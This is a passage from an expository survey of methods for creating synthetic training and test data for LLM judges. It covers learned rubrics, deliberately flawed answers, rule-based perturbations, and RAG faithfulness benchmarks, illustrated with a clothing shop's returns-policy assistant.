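1. GPT-OSS-120B reads pairs of answers and proposes criteria that tell the better one from the worse. Merging duplicates gives a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria.
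2. For each pair and criterion, the model gives a score z between −1.25 and 1.25, which is positive if the criterion favours the preferred answer.
3. The system learns an importance w for each criterion and its relevance α to each request. The sum of α × w × z over all criteria is the margin, and a positive margin means that the system ranks the pair correctly.
4. Pairs with a negative or small margin become "support pairs". For each one, the model writes another answer that is plausible but worse than the preferred one, then derives new criteria from these difficult cases.
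5. The system drops criteria that contribute little or repeat others. The whole process runs for three rounds.

To judge a new pair, the system selects six criteria from the bank using only the request. With these criteria, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human rubrics. People wrote none of the criteria, but they supplied the preferences in HelpSteer3, the dataset that yielded 36,591 examples after filtering. The learned weights mattered most. Giving the six criteria equal weight cut the score to 64.3%, while ignoring the support pairs and using every pair lowered it by only 5.2 points.

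The near-tie with human rubrics may overstate how good the system is, because RubricBench also took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared 13-word sequences with the tests, but reworded duplicates could remain. Even without duplicates, the system could have learned the preferences of HelpSteer3's annotators. On the three more general benchmarks, the system averaged 87.2%, barely above the same judge's 87.0% without a rubric.

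The bank also has a gap, even though it draws on tens of thousands of human comparisons. Its criteria cover structure and coherence but omit a basic one, whether the answer did the task. When one user asked for help polishing a personal statement, the system preferred a list of suggestions to the rewritten text.

### Repairs without human preferences

A shop with a new assistant may have no preferred and rejected replies to learn from. Yang and colleagues avoid the need for such data by testing each proposed criterion on answers that a model writes. The model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it to break the criterion. It also writes the best answer it can while ignoring the criterion, then edits that answer to comply. They keep the criterion only if the model prefers the complying version in both pairs. The second comparison removes unnecessary criteria, because following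 them doesn't improve an already good answer. Average accuracy was 79.2% with this method, compared with 71.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt.

This process uses no human preferences, and in the main experiment DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed the criteria, wrote the answers and compared them. If the model does not distinguish replies with the sale clause from replies without it, it will reject the criterion the shop needs. A second model would help only if it did not make the same error.

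*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) scores rubrics by how well they separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics, and a smaller model checks sample answers from GPT-5.1 and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B against every criterion. A criterion's "strong–weak edge" is the share of strong answers that pass minus the share of weak answers that pass. If 80% of the strong answers and 30% of the weak ones pass, the edge is 0.5. The draft with the highest average edge becomes the starting point.

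The next stage adds criteria from the unused drafts and from any requirements in the request that the rubric missed. A model then writes answers designed to satisfy the rubric, including some that are deliberately bad. A reviewer model that has not seen the rubric looks for faults and omissions, which become new criteria. Finally, the system removes criteria that weak answers pass clearly more often than strong ones, and any that an evasive answer could satisfy.

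The researchers tested the rubrics on answers from eight other models, some of them newer and stronger than GPT-5.1, because a rubric should still reveal faults as assistants improve. They ranked the answers once with the generated rubric and once with an expert's. After two rounds of refinement, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.428, 9% higher than the 0.393 achieved by the best rival method, but the two rankings still often disagree. Rubricon needs no preference labels, though on two of the four benchmarks the model also received reasoning or sample answers written by experts.

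On RubricBench, Rubricon's rubrics agreed with people on 59.8% of the pairs where the rubrics gave the two responses clearly different scores. The system trained on human preferences reached 82.8%, but it used a different judge and was scored on all pairs. The comparison is uncontrolled, but it suggests that the human preferences supplied something that repeated self-correction did not.

The strong–weak edge is limited when both models make the same mistake. If neither ever mentions the sale clause, a criterion requiring it has an edge of zero. The pruning step would keep that criterion, but the model sees no sample answer that satisfies it. The reviewer model has a better chance of noticing the omission, provided the policy is part of the task. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics. For the shop, this means checking a short list of criteria against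 the returns policy to find any missing clauses.

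## Producing answers whose quality is known in advance

The training set needs correctly labeled answers, some that meet the criteria and some that break them. Developers try to produce each answer in a way that determines its quality in advance, so that they don't have to rely on grading every answer afterwards.

Four methods are common. Suppose the clothes shop already has a correct reply to the customer with the coat: "You can have store credit until day 60 if the tags are still on. If the coat was a sale item, you can only exchange it." The table shows what each method might produce for this case.

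| Method | What goes in | What might come out | How the label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a target score | The query, the policy, the rubric and the score 2 | "Yes, we will refund your card within five days." | The reply deserves a different score |
| Answer an altered query | The same query, but about a full-price coat | "You can have store credit until day 60 if the tags are still on." | The reply still suits the original query, or the supposedly better reply has a fault |
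| Change a correct reply by a fixed rule | The correct reply and a rule, such as adding 30 to the first number | "You can have store credit until day 90…" | The rule changes nothing, or something harmless |
| Write borderline cases with a person | The criterion, its options and the person's judgment | "Store credit should still be possible at this stage." | Another person would choose a different label |

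### Asking for an answer that deserves a given score

The generators for Prometheus and Flow Judge both received a target score. This method works for any criterion that can be put into words, but the generator can miss the target. Its answers will probably be better than intended more often than worse, because developers train chat models to write good answers.

A small comparison of school essays supports the same conclusion. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), language models wrote essays for assigned school levels, and readers scored them alongside real students' essays. The models' essays scored higher in 47 of 48 comparisons within a level. The students' average rose by 21.5 points from elementary to high school, but the models' scores did not follow that rise. This is weak evidence because there were only two student essays per level, and matching a school level is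 a different task from writing a reply that deserves a score of 2.

Models also miss targets for difficulty. For *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), GPT-4o wrote wrong answers with errors that ideally only an expert would notice. A separate GPT-4o call rated each error's subtlety from 1 to 5, and answers rated below 4 were regenerated up to three times. Of the 2,092 items, 431 (21%) still rated below 4. The ratings were also a poor guide to what judges find hard, with a rank correlation of only −0.115 between subtlety and the performance of seven judges.

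A generated answer may sometimes lack the fault that the prompt requested. In *Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) print a prompt that tells DeepSeek V3 to write a clearly toxic answer to a customer's billing question. The answer printed below it is only a mild complaint that the system can be "a little finicky". The researchers present this as a borderline example, so they may have printed the wrong prompt. If the prompt is the right one, a developer who relied on it to label the answer would have labelled a mild reply as toxic.

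### Writing all the scores in one completion

A developer who wants replies for all five scores can request them separately or in a single output. In a single output, the model has its reply for a score of 4 in its context while it writes the reply for a 3, but the replies may be too similar, as they were in early trials for Prometheus.

Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, had two models answer survey questions as 2,000 people whose background details came from the European Social Survey. The models answered for either one person or ten people per completion, with the same profiles, examples and questions. Robinson compared the correlations between answers, such as those about income and trust, with the correlations among real respondents. Answering for ten people at a time raised the average error in these correlations by 48% to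 58% for Qwen3.8-27B and by 114% to 127% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Most of the extra error came from exaggerated correlations. Their average strength was 0.19 among real people, 0.36 when Llama generated people one at a time, and 0.60 when it generated them ten at a time.

To test whether the earlier answers caused this, Robinson gave the models nine finished health records and had them write a tenth. In one version, people with a higher body mass index also spent more time sitting, and Qwen's new records showed the same link, with a correlation of 0.96. Robinson then rearranged the same numbers so that people with a higher index sat less, and the correlation among the new records became −0.67. In a separate test, hiding the earlier answers reduced the error even when there was only one.

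These were survey answers, so any lesson for judge training is an inference. Suppose a model writes the shop's replies in order from 5 to 1, and the 4 happens to be slightly less friendly than the 5. The model might continue that pattern until the 1 is rude as well as wrong, and a judge trained on the set could learn to treat a cool tone as a sign of error. Requesting each reply separately might weaken such links but would not remove them entirely, as the lengths in Flow AI's data showed. A developer could check by generating a few hundred replies each way and comparing how strongly length and tone correlate with the score.

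In Robinson's main experiment, shared completions also brought the overall spread of answers to each question closer to the human spread, even as the relationships between questions got worse. A developer who checked only that a dataset had a realistic mix of lengths and tones could therefore miss the problem.

### Answering a slightly different question

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) obtained poor answers without asking for them. They started with requests people had sent to a chatbot. A model answered each request normally, then wrote a related request with a different meaning and answered that one as well as it could. The second answer is fluent and competent but does not match the original request, so they labelled the first answer as better.

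In the coat example, the altered query might specify a full-price item. A good reply to that query has no reason to mention sale items, so it would mislead the original customer if the coat was on sale. The method can therefore produce a reply that lacks the sale clause without anyone listing that omission as a fault, but only if the model happens to alter that detail.

Judges trained on such pairs scored 83.8% on RewardBench, a public test of choosing the better of two answers. Judges trained on deliberately bad answers written by a model scored 80.7%.

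The full method also trains the judge on its own verdicts. Another model supplied the verdicts in the first round. In each later round, the current judge assessed every pair 15 times. Wang and colleagues kept one verdict that matched the presumed label, along with its reasoning, and dropped the pair if none matched. After five rounds, Llama 3 70B's score on RewardBench had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%, compared with at most 87.0% using human-labelled pairs. However, its agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

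The label is wrong if the second answer also suits the original request, or if the first answer contains a worse mistake. Keeping only verdicts that match the label removes few of these pairs. If a judge chose the answer favoured by a wrong label one time in ten, there would be a 79% chance of at least one matching verdict in 15 attempts. The training set would then include an argument for the wrong answer. The filter also drops correctly labelled pairs if the judge never identifies the fault, although these may be the most useful examples for training the judge.

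Later projects use stricter labels where they can. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 17,000 pairs from altered requests and 5,000 from maths problems, where the worse answer does not match the known solution. The pairs came from an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, described in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The larger J1 judge improved from 65.7% to 72.9% on questions with checkable answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% at predicting which chatbot answer people preferred. The smaller judge gained about four points on both. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labels all its synthetic pairs with programs or known solutions.

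*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) takes the opposite approach for images by having one model write the answers and then plant errors in them. This removes the need for a stronger model, but a mistake in the original answer can reverse the label. If the model counts four chairs in a photo of five and then changes "four" to "five" to create an error, the answer labeled worse is the correct one.

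### Changing a correct answer by a fixed rule

A program can also damage a correct answer without a model's help. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses five rules: cut the last sentences, shuffle the sentences, change the numbers, delete names, or pad the answer by repeating its own sentences. A judge should always prefer the original to the damaged version. Because the rules work on spaces, digits and sentence endings, KC could apply the same program to English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. A small Qwen judge chose the original 84% of the time in Hindi but only 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, more than half of its verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. These figures are rough because there were only ten original answers per language.

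A rule may change nothing, as when the number rule is applied to an answer without digits. A rule that relies on capital letters may delete little in Hindi or Arabic, which don't have them. A rule may also make a harmless change. If the shop's reply begins "Since your coat arrived 40 days ago", changing 40 to 41 still leaves the right advice. Cutting the last sentence creates a serious fault if that sentence contains the sale clause, but not if it says "Have a nice day".

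### A language gap caused by a token limit

Mistakes in model-written answers can be much harder to notice. Ballı (2026) found this in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, which compares judges in Turkish and English. For each of 500 Turkish passages, DeepSeek wrote one answer faithful to the passage and one false answer. Three judges then had to pick the faithful one. The English pairs came from an existing dataset, HaluEval.

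One judge, GLM-5.2, scored 96% in English and 64% in Turkish. The 32-point gap appeared reliable. GLM had scored 54% in a first test with 50 Turkish items, and the larger sample narrowed the 95% confidence interval to between 60% and 68%. The other judges, Gemini and DeepSeek, scored 99% and 85% in Turkish, which matched their general ability in the language.

Ballı then looked for a cause. GLM split Turkish words into fewer pieces than the other judges did, which ruled out excessive splitting. The developer's technical reports suggested that GLM was trained on little Turkish, which supported lack of exposure as an explanation. In a controlled test, Ballı had Gemini write the false answers instead of DeepSeek. GLM scored 61% on 200 of DeepSeek's items and 100% on Gemini's, so the problem now seemed to lie in how GLM handled DeepSeek's writing.

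Ballı had noticed that DeepSeek's false answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. The explanation at the time was that the judge with the weakest Turkish would have the most trouble with very short texts.

Ballı read twenty of DeepSeek's answers only at that point, and none was a usable false answer. About 81% of the false answers were a polite opening, such as the Turkish for "Of course", cut off after a few letters. Another 12% repeated the faithful answer word for word, so the judges were comparing two identical answers. The rest were other fragments.

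All of this had a single cause, a limit of five tokens per output in the function that Ballı's program used for both judging and generating. Five tokens are enough for a judge to write "A" or "B", but not for a generator to write an answer. Gemini's answers had come through separate code without the limit.

Ballı raised the generation limit to 300 tokens and told the generator to leave out polite openings. The share of usable false answers rose from 0% to 98.8%, and GLM's score on a set of 80 rose to 100%. The paper calls this score "selection accuracy", but its methods section defines it as how often a judge made the same choice when the labels changed from A and B to 1 and 2. GLM's rate of picking the faithful answer recovered from 84.5% to 99%.

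The fault also distorted the measurement of a real preference. DeepSeek chose a version with a bullet point over a plain one 43% of the time when the Turkish answers were only one or two words long, and 81% of the time when they had 16 words or more. The short answers therefore made DeepSeek seem to slightly dislike bullet points, although it strongly favoured them in longer text.

### The test oracle problem

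Software engineers call any mechanism that decides whether a program's output is correct a "test oracle". A few lines of code can check that a list is in order, but for many other programs, checking the output means doing the work again. Ballı argues that model-written false answers are also hard to check, because someone has to read each one to tell a real falsehood from a fragment.

When a fixed rule produces an altered answer, a program can check the result by applying the rule to the original again and comparing the two texts. Ballı tested a simpler version of this check on 50 Turkish sentences, having a program change the first number in 30 of them and leave the other 20 unchanged. Comparing each sentence with its original sorted all 50 correctly. That was bound to happen, since the comparison detects exactly the fault that Ballı planted, but the test shows that the check needs neither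 a model nor a human reader.

The comparison confirms only that the rule changed the text. It would accept the reply that says 41 days instead of 40, even though the advice is still correct.

Simple checks can help with model-written answers too. A program could have flagged the false answers that copied the faithful ones. The two-word average in the length count was also a warning sign, but Ballı misinterpreted it and says that only reading exposed the fault.

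For model-written answers, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items for each combination of generator, language and prompt before calculating any results, and reporting the answers' lengths and the share of copies and fragments. The sample size comes from the formula n ≥ ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p), where p is the share of faulty items and C is the desired chance of seeing at least one. A 99% chance requires 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are, so this check is better suited to finding broken pipelines than rare faults.

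### Writing borderline cases with a person

A judge also needs examples near the boundary between two scores, where the right label depends on what whoever wrote the criterion meant. EvalAssist, an open-source tool from IBM Research, lets a person work on such cases with a model. The tool is mainly meant to improve the criterion, but the cases could serve as training examples.

In the process Santillán Cooper and colleagues describe, the user writes a criterion and its options, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". A model drafts a definition of a borderline option, which the user does not see, then writes a question and a separate answer for each option. The user decides what label each answer should get and compares that label with the judge's verdict. If the two differ, the user can revise the criterion, or have the model rephrase, expand, shorten or replace part of the answer. In their example,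 a judge flags a support reply as toxic because it repeats a customer's angry words, though it does so to show sympathy. The user then rewrites the criterion to allow this.

Because the person sets the label, it matters less if the model misses its target. The label can still be wrong if the person overlooks a fault, and other people may disagree with it.

*Generate, Evaluate, Iterate* (Do, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool with 24 employees of a large technology company. Participants used about nine test cases with the tool, compared with five by hand, and 83% preferred it to writing or choosing cases themselves. But their criteria were no better. On separate examples, the judge matched participants' own labels 57% of the time after they had used the tool and 59% after they had worked by hand.

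Agreement was far higher on the cases that participants had worked with, at 85% with the tool and 89% by hand. Participants may have fitted their criteria to those cases. They had also labelled the separate examples before they started, so some may have changed their minds afterwards.

Before building the tool, the team interviewed five practitioners. They worried about circular testing, where models in effect evaluate themselves on their own output. One warned that using model-written text for both training and evaluation could inflate the results. Another described synthetic data as a "copy of a copy" because each step can amplify bias. Many doubted that models could write good edge cases.

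Santillán Cooper and colleagues therefore call it good practice to use different models for generating and judging. But in the study by Do and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B did both, so only the participant could make up for its blind spots. One participant preferred writing cases by hand because these could include examples that the tool might not have produced. The tool's texts were also sometimes repetitive and lacked the slang and grammatical mistakes of real messages.

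### Checkable errors and imaginable errors

Fixed rules give labels that a program can largely check, but they cover few kinds of error. KC acknowledges that the five rules do not produce subtle factual errors or made-up claims that read fluently. Ballı adds that rule-made answers can read unnaturally. A judge trained only on such answers might learn to look for broken sentences.

Models can plant errors that require an understanding of the text, but the results need filtering. *FormalRx* (2026) started with 17,000 mathematical statements that had correct translations into a formal language. Claude Sonnet 4 then used a list of error types to produce 70,000 flawed translations. A fifth did not compile, and a second model checked the labels and removed about 6% of the rest. The compiler reliably shows whether a translation is valid code, but only the second model checked whether it contained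 the intended error.

Some evidence suggests that judges trained on one generator's errors can learn more than that generator's habits. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors to find false claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, using errors planted by Qwen3-32B. The detectors did almost as well on errors planted by Mistral and Llama models, with an average change in F1 of 0.01 to 0.02 on one of the three tasks. But all the generators worked from the same list of error types, so the test could not show whether the detectors would catch faults missing from that list.

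The detectors also ran on 1,161 real reviews, in which people had identified 20 genuine errors. One detector found all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms if that rate applies to whole reviews.

Real errors also tend to occur together. For *OptArgus* (2026), experts labelled 6,292 attempts by 13 models to turn optimisation problems into mathematics and code. Many faulty attempts had several overlapping errors of different severity, whereas the planted examples had one error each. A judge trained on single errors may recognise a wrong deadline and an invented fee separately, but have no good basis for scoring a reply with both.

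The shop could combine the two approaches. An employee could write a correct reply that states every relevant condition, and a program could then delete one condition at a time. This would produce a reply that omits the sale clause without relying on a model to write it, and a string comparison would confirm each deletion. The employee would still need to check the labels, because a deletion matters only if the condition could affect the customer. Leaving out the word "unworn" does no harm when the customer has said they haven't worn the coat. The shop could then use a model to write replies with faults that deletion cannot create, such as a promise that isn't in the policy.

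## Examples that contain a query and retrieved documents

A judge has to read the policy to tell whether a promise is in it, so the judge's input has three parts: the customer's query, the retrieved context and the assistant's answer. Assistants that search documents and answer from the results use a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The right label for a RAG example depends on how the three parts relate to each other, so a different document can reverse the label even if the answer stays the same.

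Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a real case in which someone wanted to know what it typically costs to build a second storey onto a home, and the assistant replied that its passages didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this careful reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the judge could also read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

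The same team tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a public set of labelled claims and their sources. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it passes. Guessing gives 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Access to the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

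### Three relations, seven cases

Three relations matter for the shop's assistant: whether the context covers the query, whether the context supports the answer, and whether the answer addresses the query. The table applies them to the customer who wants a refund for an unworn coat that arrived 40 days ago. In two rows, the search step fetched the shop's delivery page instead of its returns policy.

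| Case | Context | Answer | Context covers query? | Context supports answer? | Answer deals with query? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | Returns policy | "You can have store credit if the tags are still on. If it was a sale item, you can only exchange it." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contradiction | Returns policy | "Yes, we will refund your card." | Yes | No | Yes |
| True but unsupported | Delivery page | Same as the good answer | No | No | Yes |
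| Correct refusal | Delivery page | "I can't find our returns rules, so I'll pass you to a colleague." | No | Yes | As far as possible |
| Wrong refusal | Returns policy | Same as the correct refusal | Yes | No | No |
| Off the point | Returns policy | "We only accept items with their tags on." | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incomplete | Returns policy | "You can have store credit if the tags are still on." | Yes | Yes | Partly |

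A faithfulness judge should fail the true but unsupported answer, even though the customer gets correct information. The assistant can't have taken the rule from the delivery page, so it either guessed or relied on its memory, and it may be wrong next time. Separate labels for each relation also help the shop find the cause. The search step failed here, whereas in the contradiction it worked and the assistant misread the result.

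Kumar and colleagues also measured which inputs help a judge. Providing the source accounted for the whole gain in the errors the judge found, while stating the requirements reduced false complaints the most. Showing the question improved neither, although a judge would need it to recognise an off-topic reply.

A reference answer can make a judge less precise. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision the judge had gained from the article. A reference helped on questions with a single right answer, but a customer's query usually has many good replies, which supports Flow AI's decision to leave out the reference answers that Prometheus had used.

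### Generating everything from the rubric

Flow AI's generator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the inputs and the answer together from a rubric and a target score. For a faithfulness rubric in e-commerce, it might write the customer's message, the policy and a flawed reply.

Having the model write the documents gives the developer a lot of control. If the developer needs examples of wrong refusals, the model can write a policy that contains the relevant rule and a reply that fails to use it. This method also requires no access to private documents, so Flow AI could cover law and healthcare without real contracts or patient records.

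The disadvantage is that the policy exists only for the example. A model generating an example about store credit will probably write a short, clear passage on it, so the judge will rarely have to search for the relevant sentence. The other approach is to start from real documents and write the queries and answers around them.

### ARES: questions written from real passages

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) takes its passages from the collection that the RAG system searches. A developer also supplies at least five sample queries with answers and about 150 examples labelled by people. The generator, FLAN-T5 XXL, reads a passage and writes a question and an answer based on it. *ARES* then searches the collection with that question and keeps the question only if the passage it was based on comes first.

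These examples are the positives. The researchers made equal numbers of weak and strong negatives:

| What is wrong | Weak negative | Strong negative |
|---|---|---|
| The passage | A random passage on another subject, such as gift cards | Another passage from the same document, or a similar one from a keyword search |
| The answer | An answer written for a different passage | A model-written answer that contradicts the passage |

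They used this data to train three classifiers of about 300 million parameters each, one for each relation in the shop's table. The classifiers return a yes or no without a critique.

Some of the strong negatives may have the wrong label. If the shop stored its policy as several passages, the one about sale items could be labeled irrelevant to the query about the coat. A judge trained on that example would learn to ignore the clause that the assistant keeps leaving out. The search filter may also discard useful questions. If the collection contains this year's policy and last year's, the search may return the other first for a question written from one, and the researchers would drop that question.

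ARES tested its judges on nine mock systems built from each of six public datasets, with known success rates between 70% and 90%, and checked whether the judges ranked the systems correctly. The measure was Kendall's tau, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so one mistake gives a tau of 0.94. ARES scored between 0.78 and 1.0, using a statistical correction based on the human labels. But the mock systems' errors were passages and answers sampled from elsewhere, much like the weak negatives in training.

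Real answers were harder to judge. On a benchmark of generated answers that people had checked against their sources, the faithfulness judge was right 62.5% of the time for dialogue and 84.0% for news. Giving every news answer the same verdict would have been right 85.9% of the time. A judge trained on English questions about Wikipedia also ranked systems poorly in other languages (tau of 0.33) and on computer code (tau of 0.28).

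### Lynx and HaluBench: existing datasets combined

In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) at Patronus AI used existing datasets of documents, questions and answers to assemble HaluBench, a test of 15,000 examples, and to train a judge, also called Lynx. The test covers six sources, which *Token-Guard* (2026) describes. FinanceBench has questions about financial documents, DROP requires reasoning over passages, and CovidQA and PubMedQA use medical research. HaluEval and RAGTruth contain answers from language models. In the two medical sets, some of the failing answers are correct answers altered to contradict or go beyond the document while still sounding plausible.

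Lynx is a version of Llama 3, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, that explains its reasoning and then returns PASS or FAIL. Its prompt, reprinted in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), tells it to fail an answer that contradicts the document or adds information that isn't in it. Neither rule covers omissions, so the incomplete reply in the shop's table would pass.

Patronus AI reported that training made the smaller Lynx model 13.3% more accurate than the Llama model it started from. The larger Lynx model beat GPT-4o by 15 percentage points on CovidQA and 8 on PubMedQA, but by only half a point on HaluEval, according to figures that Flow AI reproduces. Lynx's training data included examples from CovidQA and PubMedQA, so *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* omits Lynx's scores on those datasets. Much of Lynx's lead may therefore come from training on data from the same sources.

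HaluEval has a different problem, because ChatGPT wrote its wrong answers on request. *HaluEval* (2023) acknowledges that their quality depends on how well ChatGPT followed complex instructions. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Mistral model to detect these errors and got an F1 of 0.996. The same method reached only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on their own TRIVIA+, whose errors occurred naturally. F1 tends to be lower when errors are rarer, as they were in those two sets, but accuracy also fell, from 99.6% to 87.4% on RAGTruth and 72.7% on TRIVIA+. Evidently, a detector can learn to recognise a model's deliberately wrong answers without learning to find ordinary mistakes.

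### RAGferee: wrong answers that nobody requested

In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) avoided this by letting models answer normally and then sorting the results. They started with MS MARCO, a public dataset of about 800,000 search queries, each with ten short web passages.

1. They discarded the 38% of queries marked as having no answer, because refusing those was too easy. This left about 500,000.
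2. They looked for the full document behind each passage. If a document that contributed to the answer was missing, they relabelled the query as unanswerable. The remaining documents were often still on the right subject, so a judge had to notice that the specific fact was missing.
3. DeepSeek-V3 tidied the queries and sorted them by subject, difficulty, popularity and how quickly their answers go out of date. The researchers took a balanced sample of 45,000 answerable and 5,000 unanswerable queries.
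4. Models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Phi, answered the queries from the documents.
5. DeepSeek-V3 labelled whether each answer refused appropriately, dealt with the query and agreed with the documents.
6. Fixed rules turned the answers into pairs. For an answerable query, the preferred answer was relevant and factual, and the rejected one failed on either count. For an unanswerable query, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected one was an attempt.

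The researchers also balanced how often each model's answers appeared as preferred and rejected. Otherwise, a judge could have learned to favour the style of the model with the most correct answers. They ended up with 5,000 pairs and used 4,000 of them for training. About one in ten was a refusal case.

RAGferee's errors are natural, but its labels all come from a single model, DeepSeek-V3. Coman and colleagues did not compare those labels with human judgments, and they acknowledge that using the model this way could introduce bias.

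### What invented documents leave out

Deleting the documents from a dataset is a simple way to test whether they matter. Coman and colleagues did this with RAG-RewardBench, a fully synthetic test in which a judge picks the better of two answers. If the judge needed the documents, accuracy should have fallen towards 50% without them. Four general reward models lost only three to five percentage points, and the RAGferee models improved. The researchers had a motive to criticise a test on which their own models did badly, but the other models' small losses support their view that the better answer was often recognisable without the documents.

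In *CL-bench* (2026), by contrast, experts wrote the documents and included information that models were unlikely to have learned. GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of 1,000 tasks when the documents were removed. The benchmark tests answering rather than judging, so luck matters much less and the two results are not directly comparable. But the shop could run the same check on its own training set. If a judge still did well without the policy, the judge would be learning little about faithfulness from the examples.

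Invented documents are easier partly because they are shorter. Flow AI's training set has no long documents, and its judge accepts at most 8,192 tokens. The documents in CL-bench average 10,400 tokens and reach 65,000, according to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026). In Chen and colleagues' tests on TRIVIA+, where the longest context has 94,000 characters, every detector did worse on contexts above 5,000 characters than on short ones. F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.62 for a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.73 to 0.50 for the trained detector. Some developers have trained detectors specifically for long contexts. *Luna* (2024) used real RAG data, and Patronus AI's *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model* describes a successor to Lynx trained on long financial and medical documents.

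Long documents are also hard for people to label. After two rounds of training, Chen and colleagues' individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so each item received several votes.

Tables and figures also make examples harder to judge. In *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave the right verdict on 91% of the CovidQA examples in HaluBench but on only 63% of those from FinanceBench, which include tables. It was also right on only 67% of the DROP examples, so some of the difficulty probably comes from the reasoning rather than the format. Flow Judge did poorly on JSON inputs, which also suggests that structured formats are harder to judge.

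A real search also returns documents that nobody would think to invent. For the query about the coat, it might find the current policy, last year's policy with a 90-day limit, a page about gift cards and a blog post about winter coats. Kumar and colleagues found that hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents reduced recall by only 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document of the same length was more harmful, raising false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. Last year's policy is therefore likely to be a bigger problem than the page about gift cards. A generator could write an outdated policy too, but only if the developer thought to request one.

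A judge may not need to read the whole source. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, keeping only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall. The shop could select passages this way before judging, but the selection would have to include the sale clause. Most of the numerical predictions the researchers had fixed in advance failed, so these figures may not carry over to other tasks.

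### Refusal first, then faithfulness, then completeness

When a shop compares two assistants, one reply may be more complete while the other is more faithful. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) propose a fixed order of criteria for such cases. The judge first checks whether each assistant was right to answer or refuse. If both replies give an answer, the judge picks the more faithful one. If they are equally faithful, it picks the more complete one, and if they are also equally complete, the more concise one.

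Their benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs in eight groups, each testing one of these steps. Some pairs come from existing human annotations, and models wrote or altered answers for the rest. For some completeness pairs, a model removed the parts of a good answer that relied on certain sources and expanded the other parts. The result was still faithful and about as long as the original. The shop could do the same by removing the sale clause from a reply and adding a sentence about the tags.

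The table shows how often four judges chose the right answer. OpenAI's o1 and Atla's judge were given each pair in both orders and had to be right both times. The two reward models scored each answer separately. Skywork trained one on 80,000 general preferences, and the other was trained on RAGferee's 4,000 pairs.

| What the pair tests | o1 | Atla's judge (8B) | Skywork (27B) | RAGferee (24B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
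| Refusal, when the context has the answer | 96.0% | 74.4% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Refusal, when it does not | 48.4% | 26.4% | 23.2% | 81.6% |
| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4% | 40.8% | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2% | 32.8% | 61.2% | 75.6% |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4% | 32.4% | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7% | 34.7% | 69.7% | 65.3% |
| Conciseness, questions | 15.3% | 23.1% | 43.5% | 76.5% |
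| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0% | 32.0% | 49.6% | 57.0% |
| Overall | 55.3% | 37.1% | 59.7% | 75.2% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

The judges were good at rejecting unnecessary refusals, but all except RAGferee's were poor at accepting necessary ones. General judge training can make this worse. Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct refusal 43% of the time, but a Skywork judge built on it did so only 12% of the time. Coman and colleagues attribute this to training data without refusals, which teaches a judge that any answer is better than none. The RAGferee models did far better with only about 400 refusal pairs in their training data.

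The RAGferee models also needed the documents during training. When trained without them, the models scored between 52% and 57% overall, barely above guessing. The RAGferee models' lead over o1 is smaller than the table suggests, because a reward model is twice as likely as o1 to guess right. When Coman and colleagues trained the same base models to read both answers and name the better one, those models scored between 47% and 54%, slightly below o1.

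Completeness improved the least. On summaries, the best RAGferee model did worse than Skywork's, which had no special training for RAG. None of the rules for making pairs set a complete answer against a faithful but incomplete one, so the training data contained few direct examples of omissions to learn from. A shop that used RAGferee's method unchanged would get a judge that recognises wrong refusals but may still miss the sale clause.

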